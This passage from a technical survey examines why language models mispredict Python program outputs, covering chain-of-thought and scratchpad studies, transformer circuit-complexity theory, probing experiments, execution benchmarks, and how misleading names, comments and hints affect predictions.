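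However, many of these mismatches are weak evidence that a model misunderstood the code. The researchers sorted the failures of four leading models and found that 79 of Grok-4's 88 errors on the forward task consisted of listing lines that Python does not count as executable. A model can make that mistake while knowing exactly what the program does. On the backward task, 72 of GPT-5 Mini's 77 errors were empty responses or inputs in the wrong format.

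Errors about the programs themselves are more common in Claude Sonnet 4's backward failures, where they make up 13 of 23. In one clear example, the program receives a string and a letter, and the target is a loop that runs only if the letter occurs an even number of times and at least once. Claude Sonnet 4 worked out both requirements correctly. It then chose the letter "b" for the string "abbkebaniuuwrzvr", claiming that it occurs four times, but it occurs only three times. The letters "a", "u" and "r" would all have worked.

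In this case the model correctly identified how the condition and the loop fit together and what the program needed in order to change course, so in one sense its analysis was global. Its answer was still wrong because it made a mistake in one local step, counting letters.

### When right lines go with a wrong result

The distinction between local and global understanding is most accurate when "local" refers to describing individual lines. In Qwen2.5-Coder's trace, the model states what a condition checks, then misjudges whether the actual values satisfy it. This error alone can make the final answer wrong, and longer programs create more opportunities for it.

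There is much less evidence that models work out every value correctly and then fail to combine them. The closest cases are those where a model misreports the output, but these are a small share of the failures and look more like copying errors than a failure to understand the program. The opposite, a correct result without a correct trace, is well documented in weaker models. It may also explain GPT-5's scores in CoRE, where knowing a function's purpose is often enough to predict its output.

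ChatGPT may have misapplied a rule, as Qwen2.5-Coder did, or chosen an answer without tracing the code at all, but its reported answer contains no written steps that would show which.

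## Answering at once and answering after written steps

ChatGPT answered B without writing out any working. If it chose the letter immediately, it had to get from the program to an answer without writing down the length of the string, which may be why it failed. Researchers proposed this kind of explanation before ChatGPT existed and have since tested it with experiments and mathematical proofs.

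### From scratchpads to CRUXEval

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) started from a mismatch much like ChatGPT's. Earlier work had found that large language models were poor at predicting what Python programs return, even when the models could write code for the same tasks.

Nye and colleagues attribute this partly to how the models answer. The models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through the same number of layers for every question. A model that answers immediately makes only one pass through those layers before producing its first token, whether the program adds two numbers or runs a loop fifty times.

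Their remedy was a scratchpad, an early form of chain of thought. Each token the model writes there brings another pass through all its layers, with the earlier results as part of the input. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, and then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. For a program, it contains a trace of the execution. Writing a value down also makes it exact, whereas small errors can build up if the network has to carry it internally.

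The researchers compared scratchpads with direct answers in several settings:

| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials, with examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Evaluating polynomials, after further training | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Small artificial Python programs, with examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Small artificial Python programs, after further training | 20% | 41.5% |
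| Human-written Python programs, after training on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, with 17,000 more programs to train on | 5.1% | 17.3% |

The 26.5% score depends on a slightly more lenient scoring rule, because the model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name. On human-written programs, the scratchpad helped only once the model had many traces to learn from. With even more training data, the score reached 26.6%, and about 42% of individual traces were entirely correct.

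Scratchpad training also gives a model more information than training on answers alone, which could have explained the gains. Nye and colleagues tested this for addition by training models with scratchpads and then training them to answer directly. The scratchpad training did not significantly improve their direct answers, so the models apparently needed to write the steps when answering.

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of whether a model can predict a function's output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, written by a language model and filtered to exclude demanding arithmetic. The researchers wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without notes.

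| Model | Output, direct | Output, chain of thought | Input, direct | Input, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 38.4% | 39.3% | 39.0% | 39.1% |
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 49.2% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 81.9% | 67.1% | 74.8% |

GPT-3.5 is the closest match to the original ChatGPT. Written steps raised its score on predicting outputs by 13 points, but it still got more than a third of them wrong. The steps didn't help it find inputs, which Gu and colleagues consider harder because running the program step by step isn't enough.

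Written steps can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. One CRUXEval function replaces five consecutive 7s with "seg". For the input 7747777722, GPT-4 gave the correct output, 774seg22, when it answered directly. With chain of thought, it wrote that the input does not contain five 7s in a row and gave the input unchanged as its answer. Such reversals were common for GPT-3.5 and the Code Llama models but rare for GPT-4.

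Two of the best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, score about 99% on 684 of CRUXEval's functions, according to *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026). The researchers also tried ten new inputs for each function. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%, below the 96.6% of the smaller GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5.2's original score may therefore be partly due to familiarity with the published examples. The researchers ran all three models at their default settings, which may not allow the same amount of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't establish which model is best at following a program.

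CRUXEval measures prediction only if the model can't run code, since running the code removes the need to predict. In a pilot for *Codoku* (2026), a test of program reasoning for coding agents, GLM 5.2 worked as an agent that could run code and solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists study the limits of a single pass by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit consists of gates that combine bits, such as an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work in parallel, so depth measures how many operations have to happen one after another.

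Complexity classes group problems by how the size and depth of the circuits needed to solve them grow with the input length n. In the table, "polynomially many" means at most about nᵏ for some fixed k.

| Class | Circuits allowed | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Fixed depth, polynomially many gates, any number of inputs per gate | Check whether any bit is 1, but not whether the number of 1s is odd |
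| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that check whether more than half of their inputs are 1 | Count, and multiply long numbers |
| NC¹ | Polynomially many gates with at most two inputs each, and a depth that grows like log n | Follow five objects through n reshuffles |
| P/poly | Polynomially many gates, with no separate limit on depth | Solve every problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

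Each class contains the ones above it. AC⁰ is provably smaller than TC⁰. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is also smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer that answers immediately resembles a circuit of fixed depth. A longer program gives it more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made this comparison exact for transformers with a constant number of layers. Their results depend on the precision (how many bits each internal number has) and the embedding size (how many numbers represent a token):

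| Written steps | Precision | Embedding size | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or at most on the order of log n | Constant | Polynomial in n | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| None, or at most on the order of log n | On the order of log n bits, in fixed-point format | Polynomial in n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| T(n), for any polynomial T | Constant | On the order of log n | Everything that circuits with T(n) gates can compute |

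With polynomially many written steps, such transformers can solve exactly the problems in P/poly.

The proof for the last row uses one written token per gate. Each position in the text has a code that specifies the next gate and the earlier values it needs. Attention retrieves those values, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the model writes that output as its next token. That token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so the model can use all its layers again for the next gate.

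This also explains why the content of the written steps matters. The 2022 paper that popularized chain of thought tested having a model write only a row of dots before its answer, which worked no better than answering immediately. The dots add passes through the network, but they don't store intermediate values.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, reached similar conclusions under different assumptions. In their model, precision grows with the logarithm of the combined length of the input and written steps. Without written steps, transformers stay within TC⁰. A logarithmic number of steps adds little, since transformers still can't solve any problem that requires more than logarithmic memory.

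Transformers can simulate every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state after each input symbol, if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. With polynomially many steps, they can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time. The proofs that transformers can do this assume idealized attention that averages equally over the tokens it selects and excludes the current one. They also assume a slight generalization of how standard transformers rescale their internal values. The upper limits on what transformers can solve hold without these assumptions.

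A loop that updates a few variables with a limited range of values is a finite automaton. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can immediately give the correct answer for all such loops at every input length. Writing down the state after each update removes that obstacle.

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers to follow five objects through a series of reshuffles. Accuracy without chain of thought was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions, but even transformers with few layers learned the task when they used chain of thought. The models did not solve the task well when the researchers used the intermediate results as training targets but did not let the models write them down and use them as input.

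Evidence from inside language models also suggests that the written steps help produce the answer. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether a model's internal values reveal its final answer while it is still writing. When the task was to decide whether a count was odd or even, the precise answer could be read from those values only after the model had counted all the digits. On this kind of task, the chain of thought can't just be an explanation of an answer the model already had.

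The theorems show that suitable transformers exist, but not that training will produce them. Li and colleagues also allow a different network for each input length. Because the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, they don't give a program length at which a particular model must fail.

### Following several updates in one pass

In a single pass, a transformer doesn't have to use a separate layer for each step of a program. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies chains of lookups in which each result determines where to look next. For k lookups, the number of layers only has to grow like log k. For example, if a program copies a value from one variable to the next eight times, one layer can link each variable to the one before it, and the next three layers can link variables two, four and eight copies apart.

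Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that trained models use a similar shortcut. The researchers trained small language models to predict the order of three or five objects after each of 100 reshuffles. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order from the layers' internal values. They also replaced some of these values with those from another sequence to see whether the prediction changed.

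The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms:

- The **associative algorithm** combines neighbouring reshuffles into a single reshuffle, then combines the results in the same way. After three rounds, one result can cover eight reshuffles.
- The **parity-associative algorithm** first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. It then uses a similar process of combination to find the right one among the rest.

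Li, Guo and Andreas found that, from layer to layer, the models' internal values came to represent the combined effect of longer and longer blocks of reshuffles. They found no evidence that the models computed one state after another across the layers. Models that used the associative algorithm generally handled longer sequences better, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped steeply beyond a certain length, usually close to the length they had seen in training.

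This method works well for reshuffles because any two combine into another reshuffle, and five objects have only 120 possible orders. Some program statements also combine simply. Adding 3 to `x` and then doubling it is the same as computing 2x + 6. But steps that involve rounding, or a loop that stops when a value reaches some limit, often can't be combined into one simple step. The models in the study were also small and specially trained, and the researchers leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for other tasks.

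*From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal values of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as it answers questions about code immediately. The researchers gave the model short Python programs whose answer was always a single digit. At each layer, they used a probe to test whether the correct digit could be read from the internal values. They also transferred those values into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, to test whether the remaining layers could turn them into the right answer.

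The correct digit usually became readable before the model could use it. The average delay was 10.7 layers, about 38% of the network. For some programs, the model formed a usable answer that later layers lost, while for others it never formed one.

The model reached a usable answer and kept it much less often when there were more steps. When the researchers increased the number of arithmetic operations from two to four, the share of cases in which it did so fell from 42.6% to 12.6%, mainly because later layers lost more of the correct answers. When functions called other functions three levels deep instead of one, the share fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, mainly because the correct answer never became usable.

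Chen and colleagues also copied the internal values from the point where a lost answer had been usable into a later layer. This restored the correct output in 47.8% of these cases on average, so a wrong immediate answer doesn't always mean that the network failed to compute the right one. ChatGPT could also have computed the right answer before giving the wrong one.

### Seven model settings on 400 cases

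The most detailed recent comparison is in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, the October 2026 study that found GPT-5.6 Sol better at predicting outputs than program states. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most cases use solutions to hard programming contest problems, and the rest include 30 textbook algorithms and 30 inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks.

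Each case has four questions about the same program. Two ask for its final output, one for an input that gives a shorter run and one for an input that gives a longer run. The other two ask for the values of selected variables in the longer run, either at a set point inside a loop or just after the loop ends. The models couldn't run code or use other tools.

In one case, the program goes through a string of 0s and 1s and keeps a running total. The shorter input has five digits and gives 9. The longer one repeats "01" 501 times and gives 251502. To answer the question about the state inside the loop, the model has to give three values after 501 of the 1,002 iterations.

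| Model and reasoning setting | Shorter run | Longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
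| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The percentages leave out 49 requests that received no response, 47 of them to GPT-5.6 Sol on minimal reasoning. Counting these as wrong lowers that setting's overall score to 24.5% and barely changes the others.

For the three models tested both ways, more reasoning raised the overall score by 33 to 55 percentage points. The difference was especially large for program states, where DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B got almost nothing right without reasoning. This is strong evidence that current models still depend on a chain of thought to follow longer programs. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of written steps exactly, because the providers' settings differ in how much computation they allow, and GPT-5.6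 Sol's minimal setting may still include some reasoning.

Answers were less accurate for longer runs of the same program. Across 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs, 528 went from right on the shorter run to wrong on the longer one, and 147 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by an average of 15.9 percentage points (95% interval 12.1 to 20.1).

The average drop combines settings with different results. With high reasoning, accuracy fell by 22.8 points, and only 26 answers went from wrong to right. For the remaining pairs, from the settings with reasoning minimal or off, the drop works out to 6.6 points, with 189 answers going from right to wrong and 121 from wrong to right. This drop may be smaller because these models often weren't following the run at all, so its length mattered less. They also scored lower on the shorter runs, which left less room to fall.

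According to the study, the two inputs can differ in more than run length, since a longer input can also lead through different branches, involve larger numbers or require a longer answer. The questions about program states also use a modified program and a set answer format. Each model answered each question only once, and some programs may have been in the training data. The selection favours programs with explicit loops, so it doesn't represent all code.

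The NetworkX routine shows how hard a real program can be. Only GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered any of the 120 questions about it correctly. It got 6 right, none of them among the 60 about program states.

In a separate pilot with 12 difficult programs, GPT-5.6 Sol was given a correct rule about how each program works, such as a formula for the next value. The rule raised its score from 24 to 26 correct answers out of 36 when it gave only the output, but the score stayed at 24 when it also had to write a rationale. In some answers, the model stated the rule correctly and then made mistakes in arithmetic or in tracking values. The sample is small, but these errors resemble ChatGPT's original mismatch between explanation and answer.

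### Do errors simply add up?

The drop on longer runs could come from independent errors on single steps, as in the earlier calculation for a run of 50 steps. At the same 99% accuracy per step, a model would get all 100 steps of a longer run right only about 37% of the time. To have even a 50% chance of getting through a loop of 1,002 rounds without an error, it would need about 99.93% accuracy per round.

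Researchers can test this simple model of errors by doubling the number of steps, which should square the probability of success, s. The odds of an error (the probability of a wrong answer divided by that of a right one) would then grow by a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is at least 2. For example, a success rate of 77% would fall to 59%, and the odds of an error would rise from 0.30 to 0.69.

The benchmark shows a much weaker relationship between run length and errors. The analysis covered 8,721 answers about Python programs, excluding the NetworkX cases, and adjusted for program source, question type, model setting and the largest amount of data the program held at one time. Each doubling of the run length multiplied the odds of an error by only 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11).

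Another measure tested was the total amount of data held across all steps. If models fail because they have to keep track of too much over a long run, a higher total should go with more errors. The total didn't add to the explanation, with an estimated factor of 0.86 per doubling and an interval from 0.73 to 1.01. Including it raised the factor for run length to 1.21, still far below 2. These measures rise and fall together, so their effects are hard to separate.

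This is evidence that the simple model doesn't describe the whole benchmark, but errors may still add up within a single run. The analysis compares different programs, and a long run with easy steps can be easier than a short run with hard ones. Adjusting for the kind of question also removes much of the difference between the shorter and longer inputs. The authors added the analysis after review and describe it as exploratory.

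Models can also skip many of the steps. In the example with the repeated "01", the running total after each pair of digits is 2, 6, 12, 20 and so on, which is m(m + 1) after m pairs. A model that notices this pattern can compute 501 × 502 = 251502 without following 1,002 rounds. The total inside the loop, 250 × 251 + 500 = 63250, takes slightly more work because that point falls in the middle of a pair. With this kind of shortcut, the length of the run hardly matters, but the model still has to find the pattern and do the arithmetic correctly.

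### Why this doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's answer

The program in the original question converts the string "0" to a number, counts the string's characters and divides the number by the count. The conversion and the count don't depend on each other, so the longest chain of dependent steps has only two operations. The model then has to match 0.0 to option A. No theorem rules out answering this immediately, because the proven limits apply to inputs that grow without bound.

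Models can fail well before they reach a theoretical limit, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did on programs with only two arithmetic operations. But immediate answers have improved. GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the output questions from the Python courses, although neither wrote steps first. So the missing steps can't be the only reason for GPT-3.5's errors.

Written steps would probably have made a correct answer more likely, given how much they helped GPT-3.5 on CRUXEval. Their absence could explain why ChatGPT failed to work out the length of the string. But that failure doesn't explain why it chose B, the error message, over A, so chance or something else in the question must have led to that choice.

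## What a program appears meant to do and what it does

B seems plausible because the error handler is written for division by zero, the user enters 0, and B is the message the handler would print. Anyone who assumes the handler is there for inputs like 0 will expect the message, even though no input can produce it.

### Two ways to understand a program

Savelka and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, based on Détienne and Bott's 2002 book on the psychology of software design. Code describes a programmer's intent to human readers, and it also controls a computer. Programmers therefore keep at least two mental models of a program. The functional model captures its purpose, and the structural model captures how control and data move through it, so that the programmer can simulate a run in their head.

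GPT models learn from code together with comments, documentation and discussion, much of which is about what code is for. Savelka and colleagues suspect that this teaches the models the functional side of code well, but they doubt that it teaches the structural side, partly because the training text probably contains few records of program runs.

On a functional reading, the program divides a number and reports an error if the division is impossible, so an input of 0 should produce the error message. On a structural reading, the string "0" has one character and the program prints 0.0. The two readings give different answers only because the error handler is useless. If it worked, they would give the same answer, and nobody would notice which reading the model had used.

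The hypothesis fits ChatGPT's explanation less well. ChatGPT wrote that the program divides by the length of the input, which is a fact about structure. So if ChatGPT lacked a structural model, it lacked the ability to run one for a given input, not knowledge of what the lines do.

A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT linked the 0 in the question to the word `ZeroDivisionError` without inferring the program's purpose. Under either explanation, the error's name should affect the answer. Replacing `ZeroDivisionError` with `KeyError`, the error for a missing dictionary entry, would not change the program's behaviour for any input, because neither error can occur. If ChatGPT had switched to A after this change, the error's name would be the likely cause. Other researchers have since made similar changes to many other programs.

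### Names that suggest the wrong purpose

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed the variables and functions in existing code, using placeholders such as `var0` in one version and names from an unrelated piece of code in another. The models then chose between a description of the code they were shown and a description of the code that had supplied the misleading names.

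| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Names from unrelated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could tell from the rest of the code what it did. With misleading names, they still chose the wrong description about a quarter of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, the closest of the four to the original ChatGPT, was right only slightly more than half the time. The question about the input 0 similarly had one option that matched the code's behaviour and one that matched what its wording suggested.

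However, this task asks what code is for, and names are usually good evidence of that. Shen and colleagues therefore added a test in which the surrounding code determines the answer. The models had to say whether each of 317 variables was a string, a list or another type. Renaming the variable changed each model's accuracy by at most about three percentage points, and misleading names did not consistently lower it. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 90.5% with the original names and 89.0% with misleading ones. Whether `value` holds a string is the same kind of question, so ChatGPT may well have known the answer and made its mistake later.

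The handler in the original program has a misleading name, and its code also never has any effect. In another part of the study, the models judged whether a description matched the code. Adding useless code lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 78.27% to 64.00%, while the other three models each lost less than one percentage point. The added code didn't point to a wrong answer, so it distracted the model rather than deceiving it. The result suggests that models of ChatGPT's generation were unusually easy to distract in this way.

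### Names and predicted outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested whether names also affect output prediction. They used 96 solutions from LiveCodeBench and 37 examples from ClassEval, a collection of Python classes, all chosen for their complex branching. The prompt told the models to work step by step. The table shows the average accuracy over five attempts on the LiveCodeBench programs:

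| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

All four models did worst when the names were strings that are hard to tell apart. If the models mainly inferred the result from the names, misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up, should have done the most harm. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick did better with misleading names than with neutral placeholders. A likely reason is that distinct, readable names make variables easier to track, even when their meaning is wrong. The order was less consistent on ClassEval, where Qwen3-Coder did worst with misleading names.

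Names can also lead a model to recall an output it has memorized. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times when look-alike strings replaced them and twice when misleading names did. Recall is unlikely to explain ChatGPT's answer, since the program doesn't print B for any input.

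### False comments and useless code

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of cues with 1,279 questions, 800 from CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench. They removed any existing comments, changed each program in one of seven ways, and ran it to check that it still gave the right result. Seventeen models then predicted each program's output. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the results mostly describe models from 2024.

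| Change to the program | Average drop in accuracy, immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Names replaced with placeholders | 4.6 points |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.6 points |
| Useless code added | 6.5 points |
| All three of these changes | 14.0 points |
| False comments about what the code does | 13.5 points |
| The same kind of false message in print statements | 13.3 points |
| A plausible but false hint about the result | 11.1 points |

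Lam and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on the natural language in code. The false comments lower accuracy roughly twice as much as the useless code, which supports their conclusion, but the two kinds of insertion are not matched for length. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong answers agree with the comments or the extra text interfered.

False hints lowered accuracy by 7.1 points on CRUXEval and by 17.8 on LiveCodeBench, whose programs are more complex. The larger drop is what one would expect if models rely on a hint when they can't easily work out the result. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 32.1 points on LiveCodeBench from false hints but only 7.1 from false comments.

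Chain of thought reduced the harm but did not remove it. Across a weighted mix of the changes, accuracy fell by 13.8% of its original level with chain of thought, compared with 23.2% with immediate answers. The drop in accuracy from false hints shrank the most, from 19.7% to 6.2%. The drop from false print statements shrank only from 23.6% to 19.6%, because models often used the printed messages in their reasoning. ChatGPT's option B was also an English message in a print statement, but the program never reaches that statement.

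Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore comments. When DeepSeek-V3 answered the LiveCodeBench questions immediately, it got 67.8% right without comments and 39.7% right with false ones. The instruction raised the score with false comments only to 41.8%. With chain of thought, the instruction raised that score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still below the 92.1% without comments. The model could apparently make much more use of the instruction when it wrote out its steps.

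Three reasoning models, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, handled most of the changes well. But false hints lowered o3-mini's score on LiveCodeBench by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 points at its high one, so more reasoning made the drop larger. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about a point or less, but used more than twice as many tokens.

In 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench tasks, QwQ-32B's reasoning ran to more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues describe a case in which the model had already traced the code to the right answer, -1, when it noticed a comment that gave 12. It tried to justify 12, couldn't reconcile the two answers, and never recovered. The trouble came from deciding how much to trust the comment.

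### Rewriting code without changing what it does

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, whose experts examined the reasoning behind correct outputs, also tested whether a program's form affects the answer. They used five kinds of rewrite:

- giving a variable a random name, such as `uoWIfiQc` instead of `sum`
- swapping the two sides of a comparison
- swapping the two branches of an `if` statement and reversing its condition
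- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop
- moving the last one or two rounds of a loop to after the loop

They report drops of up to 70 percentage points and conclude that even the best models are fragile. These are some of their results on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original code | Variable renamed | Last rounds moved out of the loop | Share of the original score kept after the loop change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
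| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 38.0% | 10.9% | 33% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 62.4% | 15.2% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 76.6% | 18.4% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 98.5% | 29.0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 29.6% | 30% |

The largest drops probably occurred because many programs couldn't be changed this way, rather than because the models were fragile. The scores are percentages of all the programs in the benchmark, but a program without a suitable loop can't have its last rounds moved. After this change, all nine models in the study kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores, although those scores ranged from about 33% to 100%. Fragility would be unlikely to reduce weak and strong models' scores by such similar proportions. The pattern makes more sense if only about 30% of the programs could be changed and the change made little difference to the models' results on those.

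Renaming doesn't have this problem. GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% after renaming, so almost every program must have had a renamed version. Eight of the nine models scored higher after renaming. The random names probably didn't help, but each program could have two renamed versions, which may have given the models a second chance. The exception, Gemini 3, lost almost 32 points. It also scored 17 points lower than GPT-5.2 after the change from `for` to `while` loops, so a shortage of rewritten programs can't explain all of its losses.

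In individual cases, changing a name can change a model's answer. SemCoder, a small model trained to reason about program execution, correctly answered the question about the loop that never runs, which Qwen2.5-Coder got wrong. When the researchers renamed the set `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, SemCoder got it wrong too.

The experts' labels fit the idea that some models rely on a program's apparent purpose. Besides Llama 3.2, three older models often reached correct outputs through flawed reasoning, which appeared in 50.0% of Mistral's correct answers, 44.7% of CodeGemma's and 43.1% of GraniteCode's. The share was 16.1% for SemCoder and 3.0% for Qwen3-Coder. However, the labels don't distinguish answers based on a program's purpose from lucky guesses.

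### Programs that don't do what they were meant to do

A faulty program offers a more direct test because its intended and actual outputs can differ. If a model predicts the wrong output, researchers can check whether a correct program would have produced it.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, collected incorrect programs written by language models that still passed some basic check. For HumanEval problems, for example, a program had to pass at least 10% of the tests. The researchers removed the problem descriptions, so the models saw only the code and an input, and then compared inputs for which the faulty program gives the right result with inputs for which it doesn't.

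Code Llama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 did much worse on the second kind of input. They often gave the output a correct program would produce, in some tests more often than the output of the program they were shown. GPT-4 also made this mistake, but much less often.

GPT-4 made one of its errors on a function called `correct_bracketing`, which is meant to check whether every bracket has a partner. Because of a bug, its first lines return False if the text contains a closing bracket anywhere, so the program returns False for the input "()". GPT-4 noted that the text contains a closing bracket, but then wrote that this doesn't trigger the return because the bracket comes after an opening one. The program doesn't check the order of the brackets there, though a correct one would.

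Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what may have happened with ChatGPT. Answer B is what the program would print if the handler did what it appears meant to do. GPT-4 made its mistake while writing out its steps, so a chain of thought does not always prevent this kind of error. The cause is somewhat uncertain because many of the problems come from public collections, and a model may have remembered a familiar function's usual results instead of inferring its purpose.

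The study is now mainly of historical interest, and newer evidence is mixed. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes the opposite error. When a language model wrote tests for a faulty program, it took the faulty behaviour as intended and wrote a test that expects the wrong result. Such a test is useless for finding bugs but correct as a prediction of what the code does. The kind of error a model makes may therefore depend on the task.

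The best current models also seem to resist simple misleading cues, judging by their perfect scores in Yeltekin's test.

### Why trusting names is often reasonable

Relying on names and conventions is often reasonable, because programmers choose most names to describe what the code does, and most error handlers deal with errors that can happen. If entering 0 triggered nine out of ten handlers like the one in the original program, a reader who always expected the error message without tracing the code would be right 90% of the time. If a model has to answer immediately and can't work out the result, B is a sensible guess.

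People use such cues too. Shen and colleagues cite research showing that programmers look for "beacons", familiar features that reveal what code does, and that misleading beacons give them wrong first impressions. Descriptive names also help people find certain kinds of bugs faster. Shen and colleagues therefore don't expect models to ignore names. They care whether a reader changes their mind when the code contradicts a name.

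By that standard, errors in immediate answers are less serious than those that remain when the model writes out its steps, because a model that answers immediately has no chance to write down a first impression and correct it. A person who reads a comment that conflicts with the code may suspect that the comment is out of date, whereas o3-mini often gave a wrong answer after thousands of tokens of reasoning. But none of these studies gave the same altered programs to people, so they don't show that models are misled more often than programmers.

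### The experiment that Savelka and colleagues proposed

To test their hypothesis, Savelka and colleagues proposed sorting multiple-choice questions into those about what code does and those about what it is meant to do, then comparing models' scores on the two groups. If models mainly learn what code is meant to do, they should score higher on the second group.

No published study appears to have done this, but the original scores offer a hint. Savelka and colleagues thought that true/false questions might be more likely to require simulating a run of the code. GPT-3.5 did much worse on true/false questions with code than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which often state what the code should do. However, filling in a blank is also closer to the model's training, which could also explain the difference.

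In the closest experiment, Le and colleagues tested how well models summarize a program's purpose and predict its output. On ClassEval, removing the names lowered GPT-4o's score for summaries of whole classes from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Replacing names with placeholders lowered its accuracy on outputs only from 76.6% to 70.2%. Names therefore seem to matter more for recognizing a program's purpose than for tracing its execution. On LiveCodeBench, where most variable names are already very short, GPT-4o's summaries got only slightly worse.

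One of the ClassEval programs is the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognized the game and explained how a player wins when the code had its original names. Without those names, it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. A model can thus explain code line by line because it has failed to recognize what the code is for, so ChatGPT's correct explanation is weak evidence even of a functional model of the code.

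Le and colleagues' scores can't show whether models understand intent better than behaviour, because GPT-4o graded the summaries for quality, including its own, while the predicted outputs were marked right or wrong. The output questions also used only the more complex programs. The experiment that Savelka and colleagues proposed would have a similar weakness if the questions about behaviour were harder. Asking both kinds of question about the same program would be a fairer test. For the division program, the questions could be which error the handler is for (division by zero) and which inputs make it run (none).

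## Working out the answer and picking the right option

To answer the original question, ChatGPT had to work out that the program prints 0.0, find the option that contained this result, and give that option's letter, A. If either of the last two steps went wrong, the model could have worked out the right result and still answered B.

### From a result to a letter

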